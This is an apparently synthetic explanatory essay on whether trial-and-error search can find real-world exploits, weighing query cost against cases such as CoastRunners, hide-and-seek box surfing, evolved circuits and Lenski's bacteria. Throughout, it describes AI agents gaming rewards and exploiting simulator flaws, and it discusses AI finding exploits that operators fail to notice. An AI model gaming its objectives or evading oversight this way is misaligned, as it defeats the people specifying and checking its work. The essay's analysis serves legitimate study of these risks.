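# Query cost and sample inefficiency as limits on blind search for real-world exploits

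## What blind search, trials and real-world exploits are

Blind search is automated trial and error. A program makes an attempt on a target, receives a score, and chooses its next attempt based on the scores so far, with no model of why one attempt did better than another. An exploit is a way of getting a result from a system that its designers or users did not intend to allow. Blind search has found many exploits in computer games and simulators, but whether it could find them in real machines, markets or people is an open question. Much of the answer depends on how hard each attempt is to make. A simulator can run millions of attempts in a day, while an attempt on a physical or social system takes time, costs money and may be irreversible.

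### Two exploits found in simulation

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, describes a much-cited experiment with a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a higher numerical reward. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well.

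Three of the targets stood close together in an isolated lagoon, and targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. The agent learned to steer in a wide circle there, hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, adds that the scoring rule alone does not explain the result, because the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

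The other case is a game of hide-and-seek from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of agents competed in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The simulation ran on a physics engine, software that calculates how objects move and collide. Hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them; seekers received the reverse. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

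After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps up to the shelters and climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but at 380 million total games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box under its feet and moved forward took the box with it. A person standing on a crate couldn't do this because they would have nothing to push against. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

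Surfing was one of several flaws the agents used. Dharna and colleagues describe how hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Such results are usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many authors call it reward hacking. The flaw can be in the reward, as in CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon broke none of the game's rules but the points measured the wrong thing. It can also be in the environment. The surfing seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders and did so, but they used physics that nobody had meant to include. The boundary between the two kinds of flaw is loose, since reward and environment together specify the task.

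Both searches found flaws that the people who set up the experiments had missed, and neither began with any information about where to look. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such results are relevant beyond simulators, because the bug matters less than the mistaken assumption behind it, and designers make assumptions about real systems too. Their example is a program that optimises road traffic. The person who sets its task may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

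The hide-and-seek figures also show why moving from a simulator to the real world is a large step. A standard training run needed 132.3 million games to reach the ramp-locking stage, and the computers ran them in 34 hours, or more than 1,000 a second. If physical games took one minute each and ran one after another, the 380 million games that preceded box surfing would take over 700 years.

### The vocabulary of trials

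A trial, or query, is one attempt on the target followed by one observation of the result, such as one game of hide-and-seek and its outcome. Authors count in different units, which can greatly change the total. For example, the 132.3 million games above contain 31.7 billion frames, each with its own action and reward.

Query cost covers the time and money one trial takes, the damage and exposure it causes, and the later chances it rules out. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of machine-learning engineering, where a single action, training a model, can take days. A fast trial can also have a high query cost. An agent that practises on somebody's live computer account acts within seconds, and a mistake may move real money.

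A method's sample complexity is the number of trials it needs to reach a stated level of success. The hide-and-seek agents needed 132.3 million games to learn ramp-locking. A method that needs fewer trials is more sample-efficient. Multiplying sample complexity by the average query cost gives the total query cost. Running trials in parallel shortens the wait but does not change this total.

How much a searcher learns from a failed trial depends on the feedback. Graded feedback rises with partial progress, whereas all-or-nothing feedback registers only complete success. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and returning to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward given only for winning. Researchers therefore tend to train them on the game's running score, which rises when they kill monsters,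 collect gold and descend. Agents can learn from this score, but they can also raise it without getting closer to winning. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely.

CoastRunners has the same structure, with targets as the graded feedback. A known safeguard is to reward the change in some measure of position from one moment to the next, so that moving away from the goal loses the reward gained by moving towards it. Going in a circle then gives no net reward. Rewards for hitting targets that reappear don't cancel out over a loop in this way.

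A reset returns the target to its starting state so that another trial can begin. The hide-and-seek simulator does this whenever it sets up a new arena. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that many real situations never return to identical starting conditions. The extreme case is a one-shot target, which allows only one attempt because failure alerts the target, destroys it or destroys the searcher. A guarded door is one-shot for a burglar if the first wrong move brings the guards.

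A world model is a representation that predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it. An agent with a good one could have worked out, without trying it, that gripping a box from above and moving forward would carry the box along. Zhu uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, but the narrower, predictive sense is the relevant one for search, because only a prediction can replace a trial. Yang adds that a useful model must predict the reward as well as the next state.

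Predictions and simulators can be wrong. The transfer gap is the loss of performance when something found in a simulator, copy or learned model is used on the real target. For instance, a robot trained on rendered images may fail under the lighting and friction of an actual room. Prior knowledge is the information the searcher has before its first trial, whether from training data, demonstrations, documents or its designers' choices.

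### From blind to informed search

Methods of search differ in what they start with and in how much they keep from an attempt.

| Method | Held before the first trial | Kept from each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The range of possible attempts | At most, the best attempt so far |
| Evolutionary algorithm | A way of encoding candidate solutions, and a scoring rule | The better-scoring candidates, as parents of the next batch |
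| Model-free reinforcement learning | The available actions and observations | Small changes to the policy, which favour actions that paid off |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned model | The same, and sometimes earlier recordings of the target | A better prediction of what each action leads to |
| Pretrained language-model agent | Much of what people have written about similar targets | A readable record of what happened, error messages included |

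An evolutionary algorithm scores a batch of candidates, drops the worst, and fills the next batch with altered copies of the rest. It needs no information about how a candidate works. Model-free reinforcement learning, which produced the box surfers, improves a policy, which is a rule that maps the agent's observations and current task to an action. An agent with a learned model can try candidate actions on the model first and run real trials only on the promising ones.

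Pretraining changes the starting point more than any of these. Internet text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, and Zhu argues that a system trained to predict such text can implicitly learn how actions lead to outcomes. An agent built on a language model may therefore start with a fair guess about where a weakness lies. But Dharna and colleagues find specification gaming in pretrained systems too.

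Even in the blindest search, someone has chosen the encoding, the actions and the score, and those choices build in knowledge of the problem. The hide-and-seek agents also had help during training from a second network, which estimated future reward and could see the whole arena, including what was hidden from the players. When the researchers removed this full view, agents trained with the same amount of compute did not progress beyond using ramps. Such complete information can be available in a simulator but seldom is for a real target.

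A model-free policy also learns regularities during training, such as what to do when the ramps are locked and a box is near, even though it never predicts where the box will go. Tests on the trained hide-and-seek agents suggest how limited such knowledge can be. On three of five new tasks in the same kind of arena, they learned faster and ended with higher rewards than two comparison groups, but by modest margins. OpenAI acknowledged in its post on the experiment that the agents could move objects precisely during the game but could not use that skill in other contexts without much more training.

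Under some conditions a policy must hold far more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices alone reveal how its environment behaves. If an action has probability *P* of leading to a given state, an outsider who watches the choices can estimate *P* with an error no larger than

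√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The agent is offered either-or goals. The branch it pursues shows which outcome is likelier, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probability. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent 90 percent as successful as the best possible one, the error bound is about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model, and a further proof shows that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from their choices.

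The proof assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though the world model that can be recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. Neither result shows what the box surfers knew, since they trained on one game rather than a wide range of goals. But "blind" is a matter of degree, because an agent that nobody gave a world model may acquire part of one, and doing well without one gets harder as its tasks become more varied and long-range.

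### Three positions on the cost of trials

One reply to the worry about real-world exploits is that search without a world model cannot find them, because trials outside a simulator are too slow, expensive, irreversible and few. Yang writes about how to train useful agents, but she also thinks interaction is expensive, and that this is the main reason methods that mastered games have not mastered robotics or laboratory science.

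Blind search has already exploited physical systems. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm working on a real circuit board produced a radio receiver instead of the oscillator its experimenters wanted. The search also doesn't have to take place on the target. It can run its trials on a simulator, a copy or a learned model, and then use only the finished exploit on the real system.

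## The case that real-world trials cost too much for blind search

In its strongest form, the argument that real-world trials cost too much for blind search has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind search needs many trials to find an exploit, because it cannot tell in advance which attempts are worth making.
2. Trials on real targets are so slow, costly, irreversible or few that the search ends before it reaches that number.
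3. A searcher without a world model can learn about a target only through trials on that target.
4. Therefore, blind search will not find exploits in real targets.

The argument compares the number of trials a search needs with the number a target allows. The argument includes the third premise because a shortage of real trials would matter little if the searcher could make up for it by reasoning or by practising elsewhere.

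In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of games, and nothing in the earlier scores pointed to the way the simulator handled forces. Real targets may be even harder to exploit, because people have used locks, banks and tax rules for generations, often with a strong interest in finding loopholes, and the owners have closed many of the easy ones. A new simulator still contains its programmers' recent mistakes.

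### What makes a real trial expensive

The most obvious problem with real-world trials is that they are slow. A plant breeder who crosses two varieties waits a season to see the yield. A doctor who changes a patient's blood-pressure treatment may wait years to learn whether it prevents a stroke, and a company that tries an unusual deduction may wait as long to learn whether the tax authority accepts it. A method that needs ten thousand trials in sequence would take too long to be useful on any of these targets.

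Other trials are quick, but each one wears down equipment or uses up money. A walking robot's joints wear out as it falls. Volunteers in a psychology experiment expect payment. A trader who tests how a market reacts to odd sequences of orders pays fees on every test and loses money on many of them.

An irreversible trial also changes the target, so the next attempt faces different conditions. A crashed car needs repair before the next trial, and a person who has caught a caller in one lie will treat the next call differently. Institutions can change their rules. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives an example in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). A 2017 US law capped the property tax deduction, and somebody thought of avoiding the cap by paying the 2018 tax in 2017. Just before the end of that year, the tax authority ruled this illegal in most cases.

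Some targets hardly allow repeated attempts. A space agency lands a particular probe on Mars once. A fraudster who needs one finance director's signature can practise only on that director. A country holds a national election every few years, so anyone looking for a flaw in the count by trial and error would get perhaps fifteen attempts in a lifetime.

A searcher who reduces one of these costs often raises another. Running trials side by side saves time, for instance, but it takes more equipment and makes the activity easier to notice. It also requires copies of the target. This is one of four bottlenecks that *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey by research groups in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Singapore, finds in real environments. The survey's list has a digital example for each bottleneck as well as a physical one:

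| Bottleneck | Physical example | Digital example |
|---|---|---|
| Many trials needed, each slow or expensive | Wear on a robot | Computation used by web and game agents |
| Mistakes that nobody can undo | A vehicle hits a pedestrian | An agent deletes or sends something by mistake |
| Feedback only after the action | A robot cannot easily foresee a collision | A program must often run before its result is known |
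| Few copies to run in parallel | A limited number of robots | Online services that are hard to replicate |

The digital column matters because digital trials, like physical ones, can be hard to run in large numbers. Software runs quickly, but a searcher can't reset someone else's live service or make a thousand copies of it.

Late feedback is a bottleneck because it limits what an agent learns from each trial, not because trials are expensive. A real environment shows only the outcome of the action the agent took, not what the alternatives would have done. If a robot drops a cup, it learns that this grip failed, but not which grip would have held. Without a world model to compare grips in advance, a blind searcher has to try each one. This is the best support for the premise that such a searcher learns only from trials.

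### Where agents excel and where they stall

Yang supports the claim about scarce trials by comparing what agents have achieved in different fields. Where attempts require few resources, agents have matched or surpassed the best people. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and systems built on language models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved the hard problems set at the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. As of February 2026, she saw no comparable success where attempts require many resources. Language-model agents had not replaced machine-learning engineers, robots did not do household chores reliably, and no AI scientist could make discoveries from start to finish. Because the methods that worked in the first group of fields are also available in the second, she attributes the difference to the resources that interaction requires.

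The comparison fits the argument well, but it can't isolate the effect of query cost. In Go and competition mathematics, attempts take few resources, but the rules are also exact and success is undisputed. Housework has none of these advantages, so an agent might stall there because nobody can score its work properly, even if it could make unlimited attempts. Her list also describes a fast-moving field at a single point in time.

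Her account of delayed feedback is more specific, because it describes how slow trials can damage learning as well as prolong it. To save time, large training runs use many "actors", copies of the agent that each work in their own environment and send their results to a central "learner", which adjusts the policy. When a reward takes hours to arrive, the learner keeps adjusting the policy with other results in the meantime, so the late result describes the behaviour of an outdated policy.

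Standard methods correct for this by giving each result a weight,

π_new(*a* | *o*, *g*) / π_old(*a* | *o*, *g*).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the current policy would take action *a*, given observation *o* and task *g*, and the bottom is the same probability under the older policy that took the action. A ratio near 1 means the old result still represents what the agent does. But small changes multiply across updates. If each update makes a rare action 5 percent more likely, the ratio is about 1.6 after 10 updates and about 130 after 100. If each makes it 5 percent less likely, the ratio falls to about 0.006 after 100.

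A few results with very large weights can then dominate the learning and make it unstable. Widely used algorithms prevent this by "clipping", which limits the influence of any result whose ratio is far from 1. But if nearly all the ratios are far from 1, clipping leaves the learner with almost nothing to learn from. Yang adds that expensive actions tend to be rare and may have unusually good or bad consequences, so the distortion is worst for the most important decisions.

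This is a serious obstacle to large-scale reinforcement learning on slow targets, but it doesn't affect all blind search. A learner can avoid the problem by waiting for each result, though this takes more time. An evolutionary algorithm can match a late score to the candidate that produced it, and the score remains valid as long as the target hasn't changed. Delay makes these methods slower but not unstable.

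### Rules, goals and feedback in social systems

Unlike Yang, who writes about useful work, Schneier writes directly about exploits. He calls them hacks and finds them in tax codes and sports as well as in computers. He argues that before an AI system can start looking for a hack, someone must express all the rules of the environment in a form that a computer can process. The system also needs a goal and some feedback on how well it is doing.

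Go and simulators meet these conditions easily, which Schneier thinks is why most known cases of reward hacking come from simulators. Tax law meets them in part, since much of it consists of formulas, but some provisions are ambiguous and therefore hard to translate into code. Sport is further from meeting them. Hockey players once discovered that a curved stick gave faster and more accurate shots, which the rules did not cover because nobody had thought of it. Schneier writes that an AI system would have to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the stick and puck, as well as the rulebook, to invent the curved stick. He expects the first AI-generated hacks of social systems to appear in finance, where the rules are designed for calculation, and he describes ambiguity in other systems as a near-term defence.

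His conditions help explain why trials are easier to run on some social systems than on others. Once somebody has turned the rules into code, a program can test millions of attempts against the code without involving the institution. If the rules can't easily be turned into code, the attempts have to be made on the real tax office or hockey league, with all the drawbacks described above.

But one of Schneier's own examples shows that formal rules aren't always necessary. Recommendation engines, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, continually tried things and did more of whatever increased engagement. According to Schneier, they learned to push users towards more extreme content, although nobody had programmed them to do so. Nobody had written down the rules of human attention for them. The engines had a goal, rapid feedback and a vast supply of users, and showing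 one person one more video costs almost nothing. If he is right about the effect, trials on people can be cheap enough for blind search once a company has built the means to run them.

The essay also predates today's language models, which can work with ambiguous legal text without anyone translating it into code first. Ambiguity therefore protects institutions less than Schneier expected in 2021, but a model that has read the law and its commentaries is not searching blindly.

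In a guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design cannot remove them. In slides on the same work, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products and notes that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Developers therefore have to learn some of what they need to know by deploying the product. In a hospital or on a public road, this learning is slow because mistakes can hurt people.

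The two authors also doubt that computing power can always replace experience. In chess, a program gains a decisive advantage by calculating far more than a person can. They don't expect the same in political forecasting, where they think trained teams with simple tools can already extract nearly everything the available data offer. In its account of their work, the magazine *Prospect* mentions infrequent and surprising events, such as revolutions, as something AI is likely to remain bad at predicting. Such events also provide the fewest past cases to learn from. The authors' claim about forecasting is stronger than the argument about blind search requires, since it would also apply to a system that reasons well.

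### From useful performance to exploits

None of these authors makes the argument as set out in the premises above. Yang and the survey explain why it is hard to train agents that do useful things. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI will change the economy slowly, but they say their case on safety rests on largely different arguments, chiefly that people can keep AI systems under control. Using their economic argument as reassurance about exploits therefore goes beyond what they claim. Much of the delay they describe comes from organisations that must adapt before they can use a new technology, and an exploit doesn't need that kind of cooperation from its target.

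A household robot also has to be reliable, while a search for an exploit may need only one success. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the robot is useless for housework, but a search with 300 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The search can also succeed in more ways. A robot asked to load a dishwasher has to complete that specific task, while a program rewarded for a high score can use any flaw that raises the score. For both reasons, poor results in robotics may make exploits look harder to find than they are.

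Exploits are also harder than useful tasks in other ways. Useful tasks often allow partial credit, such as for loading half the dishes, but a password is either right or wrong. Exploits can also face opposition that loading dishes doesn't, since a bank employs people to detect and block unusual behaviour.

Existing records of a target are also less helpful for finding exploits than for learning ordinary work. Yang notes that methods which learn only from recorded data must be pessimistic about whatever the data leave uncertain, since the agent cannot check its guesses. This pessimism steers the agent away from actions that rarely appear in the records, and an undiscovered exploit is likely to be one of them. Simulators learned from data have the same problem. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that they are only approximately correct and can be badly wrong about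 situations outside their training data. An apparent loophole in such a simulator may be one of its errors.

Agents' slow progress in expensive fields is good evidence that real trials are scarce, but much weaker evidence of how many trials a particular exploit would take.

### "Cannot" and "rarely"

The conclusion that blind search cannot find real-world exploits holds only if every real target allows fewer trials than its easiest exploit needs. A single success would refute it, and recommendation engines may already be a counterexample.

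A weaker conclusion is that blind search will *rarely* find exploits in real targets, and that people will usually notice the failed attempts before one succeeds. A few successes on targets that are unusually easy to test repeatedly do not refute this. System owners can also slow the search by limiting attempts, and make it easier to detect by keeping logs and investigating odd failures.

The weaker conclusion, however, also assumes that somebody is watching and recognises the failed attempts for what they are. That is plausible for a robot that keeps knocking over shelves, but less so for a program whose failures look like ordinary poor results. Success may be even harder to recognise, because an exploit of a badly chosen goal looks to the operator like a high score. Schneier gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.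 The deception lasted for years, until scientists at West Virginia University measured the cars' performance on the road. He argues that an AI system could arrive at a similar exploit without anyone realising, which is why he considers accidental hacking by AI more dangerous than hacking on instruction.

Opponents of this argument dispute different premises. Yang and the survey accept that real trials are scarce, but propose that agents work around this by practising mainly on a learned model and using the real world sparingly, to collect data and check results. Applied to exploits, this proposal contradicts the premise that a searcher can learn only from trials on the target.

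Another objection is that thinking can replace trials. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. A page on its website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, argues that a fast-thinking AI could often skip a test by finding the answer in earlier observations, and that it could also devise a quicker test or run many less reliable ones in parallel. *You can't skip exploration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposing case that even the best reasoner must experiment when it does not know the details, and that better reasoning only improves the choice of experiments.

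Both views allow that a good reasoner needs fewer trials, but they differ over how many it still needs. For a one-shot target, even two may be too many. Neither view implies that a blind searcher needs fewer trials, since by definition it does not reason about its results. If most capable AI systems can reason, the argument against blind search may be sound but offer little reassurance about them. The same applies to agents that begin with extensive prior knowledge of their targets.

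The most direct objection is that real trials are not always scarce, even for a searcher that has no model or copy of the target and cannot reason. Some physical targets allow an attempt every few seconds, are not damaged by failed attempts and return to their starting state at once. One example is a circuit board that a computer can rewire by flipping electronic switches.

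## The case that blind search has already exploited physical systems

Engineers have run blind search on rewirable circuits since the 1990s, in a field called hardware evolution. An evolutionary algorithm generates a circuit design, a computer sets the switches on a real chip to match, and instruments measure what the chip does. Because these measurements determine the design's score, nobody has to describe how the components work. The search can use any physical property that affects the output, including ones the chip's designers ignored or tried to suppress.

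### A chip that depended on unconnected cells

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first experiment to evolve a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can rewrite. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours or pass those signals along. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified the circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

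The chip received a square wave, a signal that alternates between high and low, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second). Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock, or a resistor and a capacitor, to time the wave against, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the wave completes a cycle, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from very fast parts. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

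The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the computer tested all 50 on the chip, kept the best one unchanged, and bred the other 49 from parents that it picked mainly from the top of the ranking. On average, it flipped 2.7 bits in each new string. A trial took five seconds, during which the chip received ten half-second bursts, five at each frequency, in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

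(1/10) × | *k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀ |,

where *S*₁ is the sum of the five readings at 1 kHz, *S*₁₀ is the sum at 10 kHz, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The score therefore rises gradually as the average outputs for the two frequencies move apart, and it doesn't matter which of them is higher.

Thompson needed several attempts to arrive at this rule. In earlier experiments, he had looked only at whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, and those searches failed. When he made the constants equal, circuits that passed their input straight to their output earned a small score from a quirk of the measurement, and the search never got past them. He adjusted the constants until those circuits scored zero. The final values differ by less than 1 percent.

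None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the leading circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, the leading circuit held an almost perfect 5 volts for the slower wave but still copied the faster one. Later circuits instead produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and the last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. He continued the search, saw no further change in the output, and took his final circuit from generation 5,000.

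Five thousand generations of 50 circuits make 250,000 trials. At five seconds each, these take about 14 and a half days, which fits Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment, during which he also worked on another project. The number of trials is less than a thousandth of the 380 million games played before box surfing appeared in hide-and-seek.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson wrote a program that held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when they were held constant. It failed badly when he did this to one cell whose output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, but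 he did not establish which.

The circuit exploited the chip, whose designers meant the cells to act as logic gates and to affect one another only through their wires. This was not specification gaming, because the circuit did exactly what Thompson had asked for. An engineer could hardly have planned it, since Thompson notes that doing so would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon involved.

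The circuit also depended on temperature and on its location on the chip. It worked across the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search, but it made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the circuit that had been best scored about 7 percent lower. But another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Those generations took about seven hours and 5,000 trials, about 2 percent as many as the original search.

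### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), report a search that produced specification gaming in hardware. The target was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself. Its only components were ten transistors. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so the experiment tested whether a circuit could work without one. The transistors plugged into an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination.

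Setting the switches took the computer less than 1 millisecond, the instruments took 5 milliseconds to settle, and measuring the output took 2 milliseconds. A trial therefore took about 8 milliseconds, which would allow nearly 11 million trials a day. Bird and Layzell do not give the population size or the number of generations, so the number of trials they ran is unknown.

In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (strength) of an oscillation. The searches got nowhere. Transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which random circuits almost never meet, so the early circuits gave the algorithm nothing to select from. He then decided to reward any output at all, even noise. For signals above 60 Hz (cycles per second), the new score was

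*a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − | *f*_target − *f* |).

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and *k* is a constant that converts frequency into volts. The ratio increases as the signal gets steadier, and the last bracket increases as the average frequency gets closer to 25 kHz. A signal that averages 20 kHz scores 80 percent of the maximum for frequency if it is perfectly steady, and 40 percent if its lowest reading is half its highest.

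Signals at or below 60 Hz earned only *a*. This was a precaution against mains hum, the 50 Hz signal from British wiring, which could be mistaken for an oscillation. The experimenters had therefore foreseen and blocked one outside signal that might earn a score.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Their circuits came within 1 percent of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts, and Bird and Layzell describe them as the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency. The experiment is famous for its other circuits. Some of these scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Instead of oscillating, they were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

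A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial, and the input was an open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters confirmed the high impedance by moving a hand towards the circuits. In many circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose as the hand approached and stayed high until the person touched an electrical earth.

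The reward for noise explains both results. The search could not start without it, but it also let a good amplifier score well without ever oscillating. The NetHack agents' running score had the same drawback.

### What the simulation left out

Bird and Layzell could not work out how the successful oscillators kept time. They simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real ones (the small amounts of charge that wires and components store unintentionally), but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. A search in that simulator would have given these designs no credit for oscillation, so it could not have found them. It would also have missed the radio, unless someone had thought to include the printed tracks and the radio waves from nearby computers.

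They conclude from this that it is practically impossible for a simulated search to produce a new kind of sensor, because a programmer must specify in advance how a simulated device can interact with its surroundings. If they are right, the argument from query cost leaves out an advantage of physical trials. Each physical trial is slower than a simulated one, but it tests the circuit against everything in the room.

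An earlier experiment by Layzell qualifies this conclusion. Some of his circuits worked only while he had an oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. One of these circuits also worked in simulation when he represented the oscilloscope as a resistor. A simulator can therefore reproduce this kind of exploit once somebody knows what to include, even if nobody would have known beforehand.

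The oscillators were at least as sensitive to their surroundings as Thompson's chip. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some circuits stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and filters. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits depended on an initial condition, such as electric charge, that only this sequence produced.

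This sensitivity limits what such exploits could do outside the laboratory. A method that works on one board may fail on the next, or on the same board after a small disturbance. More trials on each new target may repair the method, as they did on the chip, but a searcher who has to succeed on the first attempt cannot run them.

This has also happened outside electronics. Bird and Layzell know of one earlier device that built its own sensors by trial and error, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. The method needed no computer, but Pask had to supply the reward. When the device did something he wanted, he allowed it more current, which let it grow further. Within about half a day, it could distinguish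 a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, because thread growth happened to be sensitive to vibration. He grew other versions that detected magnetism or acidity.

### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Natural selection is also a blind search. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and those that lead to more offspring become more common. Natural selection has produced many ways for organisms to exploit one another, but nobody recorded how many trials these took. The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* is more informative, because researchers have counted its generations.

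Lenski's experiment follows twelve populations of *E. coli* in a liquid that contains glucose, which they eat, and plenty of citrate, which the species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 15 years, cells in one population became able to eat citrate. None of the other eleven populations had done so after 30 years and more than 60,000 generations.

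According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the first cells that could use citrate appeared around generation 31,000 and used it only weakly. A mutation had activated a transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, in conditions where it was normally inactive. By generation 33,000, cells that used citrate better had evolved, and the population had grown several-fold.

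Researchers then replayed the evolution of this population and found that the outcome depended on its history. Access to citrate was harmful before the cells adapted to feed on acetate released by other cells, and slightly beneficial afterwards. By then, mutations with large benefits had also become rare, so faster-growing rivals did not immediately displace the weak citrate users. A blind search that keeps only improvements can keep a change if it is immediately beneficial, so selection would have removed citrate users that appeared too early.

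The number of mutations needed to exploit citrate fully also depended on the starting strain. For each citrate it brings in, the citrate transporter expels a smaller molecule, such as succinate, so the cell gains six carbon atoms but loses four. To get the full benefit, the cell needs a second transporter to recover the expelled molecule. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 comment on the mutants, points out that Lenski's strain, *E. coli* B, needs a further mutation to produce this second transporter in the conditions of the experiment. K12, a closely related laboratory strain, already produces it when succinate is present.

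If each new cell counts as a trial, even a population of a million cells would make 31 billion trials in 31,000 generations. Generations averaged about six a day, which is slow compared with tests on a chip, and the search succeeded only because so many cells were alive at once.

The comparison with exploits is loose, since bacteria have no designer whose intentions they could violate. But the experiment does show that a search without foresight can reach a previously inaccessible resource. It also supports the opposing side, because eleven populations had the same resource and failed to use it for three decades. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, followed citrate users through another 2,500 generations and found that the bacteria still had substantial cell death and were poorly adapted to their new food.

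### One anecdote in 26

The chip and the radio are both decades old. The collection by Dharna and colleagues covers many kinds of machine learning, so it gives a rough check on how common such cases are. Of its 26 anecdotes, only the evolved radio involves a search that ran its trials on physical hardware.

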